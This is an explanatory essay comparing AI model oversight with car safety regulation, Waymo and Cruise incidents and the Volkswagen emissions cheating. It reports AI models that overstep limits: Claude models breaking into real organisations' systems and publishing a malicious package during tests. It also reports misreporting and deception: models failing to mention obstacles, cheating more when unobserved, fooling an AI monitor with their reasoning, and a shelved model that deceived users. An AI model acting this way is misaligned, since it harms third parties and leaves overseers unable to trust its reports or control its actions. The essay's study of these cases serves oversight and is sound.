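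On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found no plan to deceive regulators but criticized poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

The penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. It agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, because it could no longer operate in its most important city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

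The accident would have appeared in the crash statistics because the woman was injured, but the statistics would not have shown that the car drove off with her underneath. Regulators learned that because the car recorded video and they eventually obtained all of it. Compulsory reporting works much better when authorities can demand the original recordings and punish a company for an incomplete account.

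### Waymo's freeway ban and recalls

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a freeway closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was injured. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026). By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one before it had a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

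The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so the ban does not contradict it. Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so the problem arose where its statistical evidence was weakest. Crash statistics also miss dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars passed school buses that had stopped for children, and a regulator that waited for a child to be hit would have acted too late.

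Regulators are looking for measurements that would give them earlier warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a study in October 2026 of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. The study tested whether simple measures could tell crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a measure could help flag a bad software version sooner, but it would not catch a car that enters a closed road with plenty of space ahead.

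### What a general-purpose model lacks

Waymo's record covers a narrow activity. The company chose its cities, mapped their streets and added freeways later, and the cities in its data get almost no snow. People use a general-purpose AI model for medical advice, computer code and much else that its developer never planned for. Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for frontier models therefore tend to cover dangerous capabilities without reference to a particular setting. A hospital that uses such a model only to summarize patient records could define the conditions of use and test the product under them. The evidence would apply to that product and only slightly to the model's other uses.

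People can also count the harm that driving causes, because a crash leaves damaged cars, injured people and often an insurance claim. If a model helps someone find a weakness in a company's software, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Even where investigators can trace the harm, they may have little to compare it with. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers by using police records from the same streets, but nobody records how many attackers would have succeeded without a model's help. Comparing models with professionals is more practical for ordinary work such as coding.

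Waymo's finding depends on about 180 crashes in which someone was hurt. The public may accept those crashes because human drivers would probably have had many more like them, but no government could let a model contribute to a series of biological attacks to measure how often it happens. Evidence about harms this serious has to come before release, and RAND showed that even for cars, test-driving could prove little at that stage.

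Compulsory reporting and permits that an authority can withdraw depend mainly on law, so governments could introduce them for AI without waiting for better science. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because it lacked mileage data for the other companies, so a reporting rule for AI should cover how much people use a model and for what. Withdrawing permission could even be easier than with cars if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch off the model or one of its features without a recall. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

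## Diesel emissions tests and AI models that recognize a test

Waymo's crash record comes from ordinary streets, so it doesn't depend on whether its cars drive differently during a test. Regulators of car exhaust relied on a laboratory test for decades. By 2015 Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognize that test, and many of them polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. AI evaluators have a related problem, because frontier models can often recognize a test and may behave differently as a result.

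### A test that every carmaker knew in advance

Before a new car could go on sale in Europe, a national authority had to grant it type approval, which confirmed that the design met the rules. To test emissions, a technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes while instruments measured the exhaust. The United States used a different pattern, and carmakers ran most of the tests themselves, though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some. Because the pattern was fixed, authorities could compare cars fairly and check a disputed result, but manufacturers also knew exactly what their cars would have to do.

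Volkswagen's engineers could not get their diesels to meet the American limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and help form smog, at the cost and durability the company wanted. Instead, they programmed the engine computer to recognize the official test. According to the EPA's September 2015 violation notice, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software turned them down, and nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

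The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, uncovered this by accident. It expected diesel cars sold in the United States to be cleaner than those sold in Europe because the American limits were stricter, and in 2013 it hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from three of the American-market cars on California roads. The university had already developed portable instruments after a 1998 settlement over truck engines whose software increased pollution at highway speeds.

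The team published its results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit of 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed when tested on rollers at the state regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads. Its results showed that a diesel could meet the limit on the road and that the instruments were not reading high.

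Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled about 500,000 cars in December 2014. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the authorities made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

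Other carmakers' diesels also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014 the same research group found that 15 modern diesels emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. A German government inquiry later found that many manufacturers turned down their emission controls at temperatures below the laboratory's, which they said protected the engine. Software like that can pass a test without recognizing it, because the emission controls work well in the conditions where the test takes place.

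### Evidence that models can tell

According to The Decoder, researchers from the training program MATS and the evaluator Apollo Research found in 2025 that leading models could tell tests from real use nearly as well as people, although the models overestimated how often they were being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it undermines a test only if it changes what the model does.

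Several experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), described how models did more covert harm when researchers directly removed this awareness and less when they added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, wrote that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

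*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that gave Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also mentioned that the task measured behavior. The same addition lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording that had looked most promising in earlier tests, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw that nobody had planted in an ordinary programming benchmark, so a low cheating rate on obvious traps may be poor evidence of how a model behaves in everyday work.

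OpenAI has reported a similar trend. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Two months later, the next model showed more signs of this awareness, according to highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz expects future versions always to know when they are being tested. The highlights support a weaker conclusion, because a model could show more signs of awareness just by mentioning it more often.

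A model's awareness of being tested is harder to measure when the model doesn't mention it. *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time*, an article on the technology blog RoboRhythms, described an Anthropic method that translates a model's internal activity into text. The method detected signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real sessions.

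Testers can sometimes make a test much harder to distinguish from real use. When researchers built simulated coding sessions that closely resembled real ones, four models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling the two apart. That result covers only coding, and newer models have since surpassed those four.

### Who seems to be asking

In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models also respond to the apparent identity of the user. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude with 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organizations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. They identified each user to Claude through an email address and a short memory file. The tasks, each with about 100 items, were the same for every user. Claude had to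 predict its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

With the names of well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some individual names had much larger effects. With the name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence about the people named.

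They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, significantly in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their written reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3% of cases, but their behavior still shifted.

The average effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues pursued only tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. More clear-cut tasks, such as judging whether another model had cheated, showed no effect. The study also measured stated confidence rather than conduct, so it does not show that models hide dangerous behavior from auditors. Invented employees of AI organizations produced a weaker shift in the same direction. This finding is more practical for auditors, because an evaluator's work email address could slightly change the result, and the model's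 reasoning might not show it.

### Real systems that models treated as a test

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. By September, the company had found a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment. In each test, an outside partner had told the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and had said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

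In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

Anthropic at first largely accepted that reasoning, then decided that it should not have. Its researchers reran the model from points in the record, adding clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a way that favored finishing its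 task.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to such errors because many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean toward assuming that it is in another simulation.

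Volkswagen's cars always ran cleaner when they detected a test, so the laboratory figures understated their emissions on the road. An AI model that recognizes a test can look either better or worse than it would in real use. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. The result might reveal recklessness that would carry over to real systems, or it might partly reflect an unconvincing simulation, so no fixed correction can turn such a score into a prediction about real use.

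### Where the comparison breaks down

People at Volkswagen designed the deception, which outsiders could find in the engine software's code. In 2017 a team of computer scientists examined about 900 versions of the software and found the test-recognition function in about 400 of them, under a label that suggested it controlled engine noise. An AI model's ability to recognize a test comes from the same billions of numbers as everything else it does, so there is no separate function to find.

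Developers train models on huge numbers of artificial tasks and reward high scores, so a model may learn to pick up clues about how a task is scored even if no one intends it to. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario "metagaming". It considers such reasoning harmless in itself, but warns that a model could use it to get around safeguards and may stop writing it down.

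A developer's choices still matter. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. This product decision, made with poor information, was more like the carmakers' temperature settings than Volkswagen's fraud. Regulators dealt with those settings by changing the test for everyone, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

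### The diesel remedies applied to AI

The European Union had been preparing an on-road test before the scandal and made it compulsory for new car models in September 2017. A car drives through ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes with instruments attached to its exhaust. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, a margin that regulators later reduced.

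The AI counterpart would be to study what models do for real users, and experts disagree about its value. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues auditors cannot trust test environments alone and must sample the model's behavior when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, objects that random sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

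Chiodo is right about common behavior, such as a model misreporting its work, but Steinhardt's objection is stronger for rare and severe harms. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, so three cars were enough to expose the problem. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including an example. Sampling also starts after release, when the harm may already have happened.

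Developers can narrow the gap between tests and real use by simulating real use before release. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, using its own staff's coding traffic to forecast misbehavior. West Virginia University didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars, but outsiders would need OpenAI's help to repeat its simulation, because the company holds the records and users expect privacy.

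Checks on cars already in service have a closer counterpart in AI monitoring. European governments must now test at least one car for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before. AI companies can check far more than that. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access after finding the fourth incident, which its first, smaller search had missed. The quality of the checking is a bigger problem than the quantity, because written reasoning can mislead an AI monitor but not an exhaust analyzer. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it accepted the written reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

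Disclosure rules transfer less well to AI. American rules already required carmakers to declare any software that reduced emission control in normal driving, and Volkswagen broke them. Europe added stronger disclosure rules in 2016. Engineers can list the conditions that trigger such software because they wrote them, whereas an AI company may not know what changes its model's behavior. It could still disclose whether evaluators received the same version as customers, and how closely the training resembled the tests. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication to clarify, among other things, which evaluations it had built after training. A company that secretly gave evaluators a better-behaved model would be repeating Volkswagen's deception, and a law could prohibit that without any advance in AI science.

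Regulators also gained or began using wider powers to retest cars. In September 2015 the EPA told carmakers it might test their cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. An AI regulator could likewise vary its tests without notice and buy access through ordinary accounts to avoid revealing its identity. It would still need the developer's cooperation to read a model's full reasoning or test the model without safeguards.

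Anthropic has given the nonprofit evaluator METR wide access to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, which can be extended if both agree. California's regulator did not need Volkswagen's agreement to keep testing, and it could refuse to approve the next year's cars.

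## How AI companies test their models and what outside evaluators have found

Unlike Volkswagen, OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to release a new model in 2026. In September, OpenAI itself decided to cancel a model after its own tests showed that the model failed a standard the company had set.

### How OpenAI came to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks that summer to improve isolation and monitoring, according to the company, after an incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.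 OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August under its own new requirements.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in mid-August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down and considered its own safety measures solid enough. Anthropic and OpenAI were judging different models, so both could have been right. But each was judging its own product while, according to the same article, preparing to sell shares to the public.

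In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company said it had introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a check that comes before even its own staff may use such a model. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company made the decision because the model showed what it considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

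*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. This makes the failure more serious, because a model that works alone for hours has more chances to exceed its instructions and fewer people watching when it does.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a product, even when stopping is expensive. Boeing's engineers had a similar opportunity when they classified a failure of MCAS, but they chose the class that let the design go ahead. However, outsiders learned from a newspaper that Astra had failed, and they have no comparable way to learn about a model that passed when it should have failed. OpenAI also sets its own thresholds, which it raised in August and could lower.

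Cancelling a release also leaves the model on the company's servers. According to its publications list, the nonprofit evaluator METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, so testing only before release is not enough. Jain made a similar point when she said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

### The model that passed

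OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

These results suggest that OpenAI used the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, partly as what Europe's railway rules call a reference system, although it had been in use for only about two months, which left little time to show that it was safe.

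OpenAI also had to weigh fewer improper actions against more omissions, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the model is used. A programmer who runs the finished code will soon notice a missing file, but a manager who reads only the model's summary may not. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. Customers who use the model outside Codex would have to write similar instructions themselves.

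Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree with its answer. In a regulated industry, someone other than the manufacturer would at least have to accept the trade-off, as the nuclear regulator ONR does when an operator explains which improvements it has rejected.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, covers its models as of 15 July and assesses the danger of misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging safety research or giving itself access to systems it should not control. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, in February, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

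The argument has eight main claims and resembles a safety case. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then says that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm. It calls it "very unlikely" that a model is badly misaligned in almost everything it does without Anthropic knowing, and it expects little harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Finally, it argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, although it rates this as only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is pervasive.

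Much depends on how the company gets to "very unlikely". It offers four arguments, none of which is that strong alone:

- its experience with earlier Claude models;
- its experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong;
- an examination of how it trained the models in question;
- its alignment tests on those models.

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is pervasively misaligned, and each argument alone would reduce the probability to 20%. That means each divides the odds by four. If the arguments are independent, the four together leave odds of

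(1/4)⁴ = 1 to 256, or a probability of about 0.4%.

Now suppose that a model good at hiding its aims would have produced the same reassuring results in all four cases. Three of the results would then add almost no evidence to the fourth, and the probability would stay near 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but Knight and Leveson found the same kind of dependence between supposedly independent programs.

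Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. It lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly as models get larger. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model might well find errors in an argument about itself, but no regulator described so far would count it as an independent assessor.

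### METR's partial agreement

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text, but it cut nothing, and METR said its conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed it.

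Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

That last doubt is the most damaging. If Anthropic's method would probably have rated a dangerous model "low" too, the rating is only weak evidence that the company's model isn't dangerous.

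Agreement based on limited capability also won't last long. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan undetected is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. But Anthropic is trying to build models that can carry out complicated plans. As it succeeds, the safety argument will have to depend more on alignment training and safeguards, the two parts METR found less convincing. A nuclear operator whose safety case depended so heavily on one layer of protection would have to strengthen the others before that layer weakened.

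METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), gives a reason not to expect much time. It examined the danger that models might speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold that the company meant to use as an early warning.

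For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff found previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether the reviews changed anything

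METR had also reviewed Anthropic earlier. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) examined the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was "very low but not negligible". METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic prepared a revised report, and METR planned a second review of it.

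Two months later, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about the risk from automated research. Anthropic again proposed changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see what METR first objected to and what Anthropic did in response. This is much better practice than on the Nimrod, where QinetiQ approved a safety case without reading the reports behind it.

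However, the changes were to documents. An inadequate risk report does not appear to require Anthropic to stop using or selling a model, whereas a British nuclear operator with an inadequate safety case may have to keep its reactor shut, as EDF did at Hunterston. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has complained that, in the current version of its safety framework, Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

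Flexibility is useful when a rule written two years ago no longer fits the technology. But it also means METR's criticism can affect a release only by persuading or embarrassing people at Anthropic. A company that cares about its reputation may respond to both, but regulators of aircraft and reactors do not rely on companies to do so.

### Moving evaluators inside the company

Outside testing began with much less access. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of skills such as deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a typical later example, an assessment of strategic deception and sabotage that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier models and with its own pre-release versions. A report on third-party assessment from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded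 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats such work as a complement to the developer's own testing. In that arrangement, an outside team tests a finished or nearly finished model for a limited period and sees little of how the company trains it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

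Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. It had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though such a pledge is less binding than a license condition.

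In mid-November OpenAI followed with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | The company's power over publication |
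|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| METR's review of automated research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, nearly as Anthropic's own risk team does | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
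| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More control than over METR |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

A scope agreed in advance can leave gaps between what different assessors check, as it did with the Cambrian speed-limit software. Similarly, four assessors with different assignments at OpenAI may each do good work while no one checks the whole argument for releasing a model.

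### What redaction takes away

Reviewers with more access had to leave out much of what they learned, while those with the least access published everything they wrote. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

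It is reasonable for Anthropic to protect evidence about how much AI speeds up its research. That evidence probably includes the methods that produce the speedup, and publishing them could make the race among AI companies worse. METR has also had security problems in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

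METR negotiated the right to disclose that a redaction took place and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Its assessment also includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures make it much harder to remove material secretly, but readers still cannot check the reasoning. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together. Two competent evaluators could therefore have interpreted it differently, and the public would have no way to judge which was right.

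The same is true of much safety assurance elsewhere. Airline passengers don't read certification documents, and Boeing doesn't publish all of them. Passengers rely on the FAA, which can see the documents, and on foreign authorities, which can request them and reach their own decisions. A second evaluator with full access to Anthropic's unredacted evidence would serve a similar purpose without revealing anything to competitors. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Her point holds even though Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

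### Bank examiners as a model and a warning

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September and cited banking as a precedent. American bank regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks, where they can attend meetings, question staff and see problems well before they appear in public accounts. This gives them a clear advantage over inspectors who visit only occasionally, as in the superficial inspection of Piper Alpha.

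Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank examiner because an examiner works for the government and has legal powers, while METR stays at Anthropic as long as Anthropic wants it there. Gyges also doubts that an organization of about 35 people can keep track of a company with thousands of employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. It does not accept cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models.

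In its October terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, which addresses one part of this criticism. METR can also go further than bank examiners by publishing its findings, since their reports are generally confidential. But the central objection remains, because being able to publish a finding does not give METR the power to act on it. METR itself said years ago that it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight.

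Legal powers would not remove the danger of capture, in which supervisors come to see things the company's way. David Beim, a finance professor who examined the New York Federal Reserve's supervision after the financial crisis, reported in 2009 that its staff were often too deferential to banks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in one of its offices, although dozens of federal examiners with access and authority were assigned to the bank. A Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had withheld information, but also that examiners had failed to follow up on large breaches of risk limits shown in the bank's routine reports.

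Daily contact can cause this without any dishonesty. Evaluators who work beside a company's safety team depend on it for explanations, hear its reasons for every compromise, and may find it awkward to call a colleague's work inadequate. They might also hope to work at the company. Bank regulators limit these pressures by moving examiners between banks and restricting when senior examiners can take jobs at a bank they have just supervised. METR and the AI companies could adopt both rules now by contract.

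Judging by its published work so far, METR doesn't seem to have been captured by the companies it reviews. It called one report inadequate five days after Anthropic announced the new access, although the reviewers had worked under the old terms. In November, with far more access, it questioned whether Anthropic had missed its own early-warning threshold. Two reviews are too few to rule out capture, which tends to develop over years, and they don't show what METR would do if it thought a profitable model should be withdrawn.

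The lack of power seems the more urgent weakness. A captured regulator can recover under new leadership because it still has its legal authority, but even a fully independent METR could only publish its objection and hope that someone acted. Relying on METR at both OpenAI and Anthropic is also risky, because a blind spot in its methods could let the same danger go unnoticed at both companies.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

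Better access gives evaluators a clearer view of the tests, but many of the tests are weak. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people use it to make claims about.

Around half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear, agreed definition. If a test of "harmlessness" counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. So would a model that refuses requests in the test's usual wording but answers them when they are reworded. A hospital could not learn from either score whether the model gives safe advice about medicines.

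Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether a difference of a point or two is noise. If a model gets 90% on 500 questions, the uncertainty from the choice of questions alone is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so a model that scores 91% is not clearly better. This matters whenever a company argues that its new model is at least as safe as the old one.

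Bean and colleagues reviewed published research benchmarks. The tests that companies design for their own safety decisions may be better, but outsiders often cannot tell. The review's recommendations, such as defining the quality being measured and reporting uncertainty, require more work but no scientific breakthrough. Requirements validation in other industries is also meant to check whether a test measures the right thing. The Newcastle train door, for example, passed a precise, repeatable test that used the wrong object.

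### The ceiling and the floor

Even a valid test can overstate a model's reliability if models get only one try at each question. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted as correct only if a model got it and its close variants right on every try, the same five models averaged 86%.

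A simple example shows why the two figures can differ so much. Imagine two models that both get 97% on a single try. One always fails on the same 3% of questions, so it would still score 97% if testers asked everything five times and accepted only a perfect record. The other has a 3% chance of failing on any question at any time. Its score would fall to

0.97⁵ ≈ 86%.

The exam used variants as well as repeats, so its 86% did not come from this formula. But a fall of about ten points means that, on roughly one question in ten, the models could give a correct answer and sometimes failed to. A person who tried such a question once and got a good answer would wrongly conclude that the models answer it reliably.

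Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do when things go well (its ceiling) and hide the level it can be relied on to reach (its floor). Developers have good reasons to care about the ceiling, which shows progress and attracts customers. Safety assurance usually requires evidence of the floor, which is why an aircraft's brakes would not be certified on the basis of their best landing.

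The gap grows when a model works as an agent. If each step of a task has a 3% chance of an error and the model corrects none of them, it will complete a 20-step task without an error only 54% of the time. Agents often notice their mistakes and try again, so the real figure is higher, but the GPT-6.2 tests suggest they don't always tell the user when something has blocked them.

Humanity's First Exam cannot show how often a model would fail in real use, because its questions are unusually hard for models and ordinary questions may produce fewer errors. It also has only 544 questions, while a nuclear protection computer might need 30,000 tests without a failure. By the 3/n rule, a model that answered all 544 correctly could still fail on about one similar question in 180.

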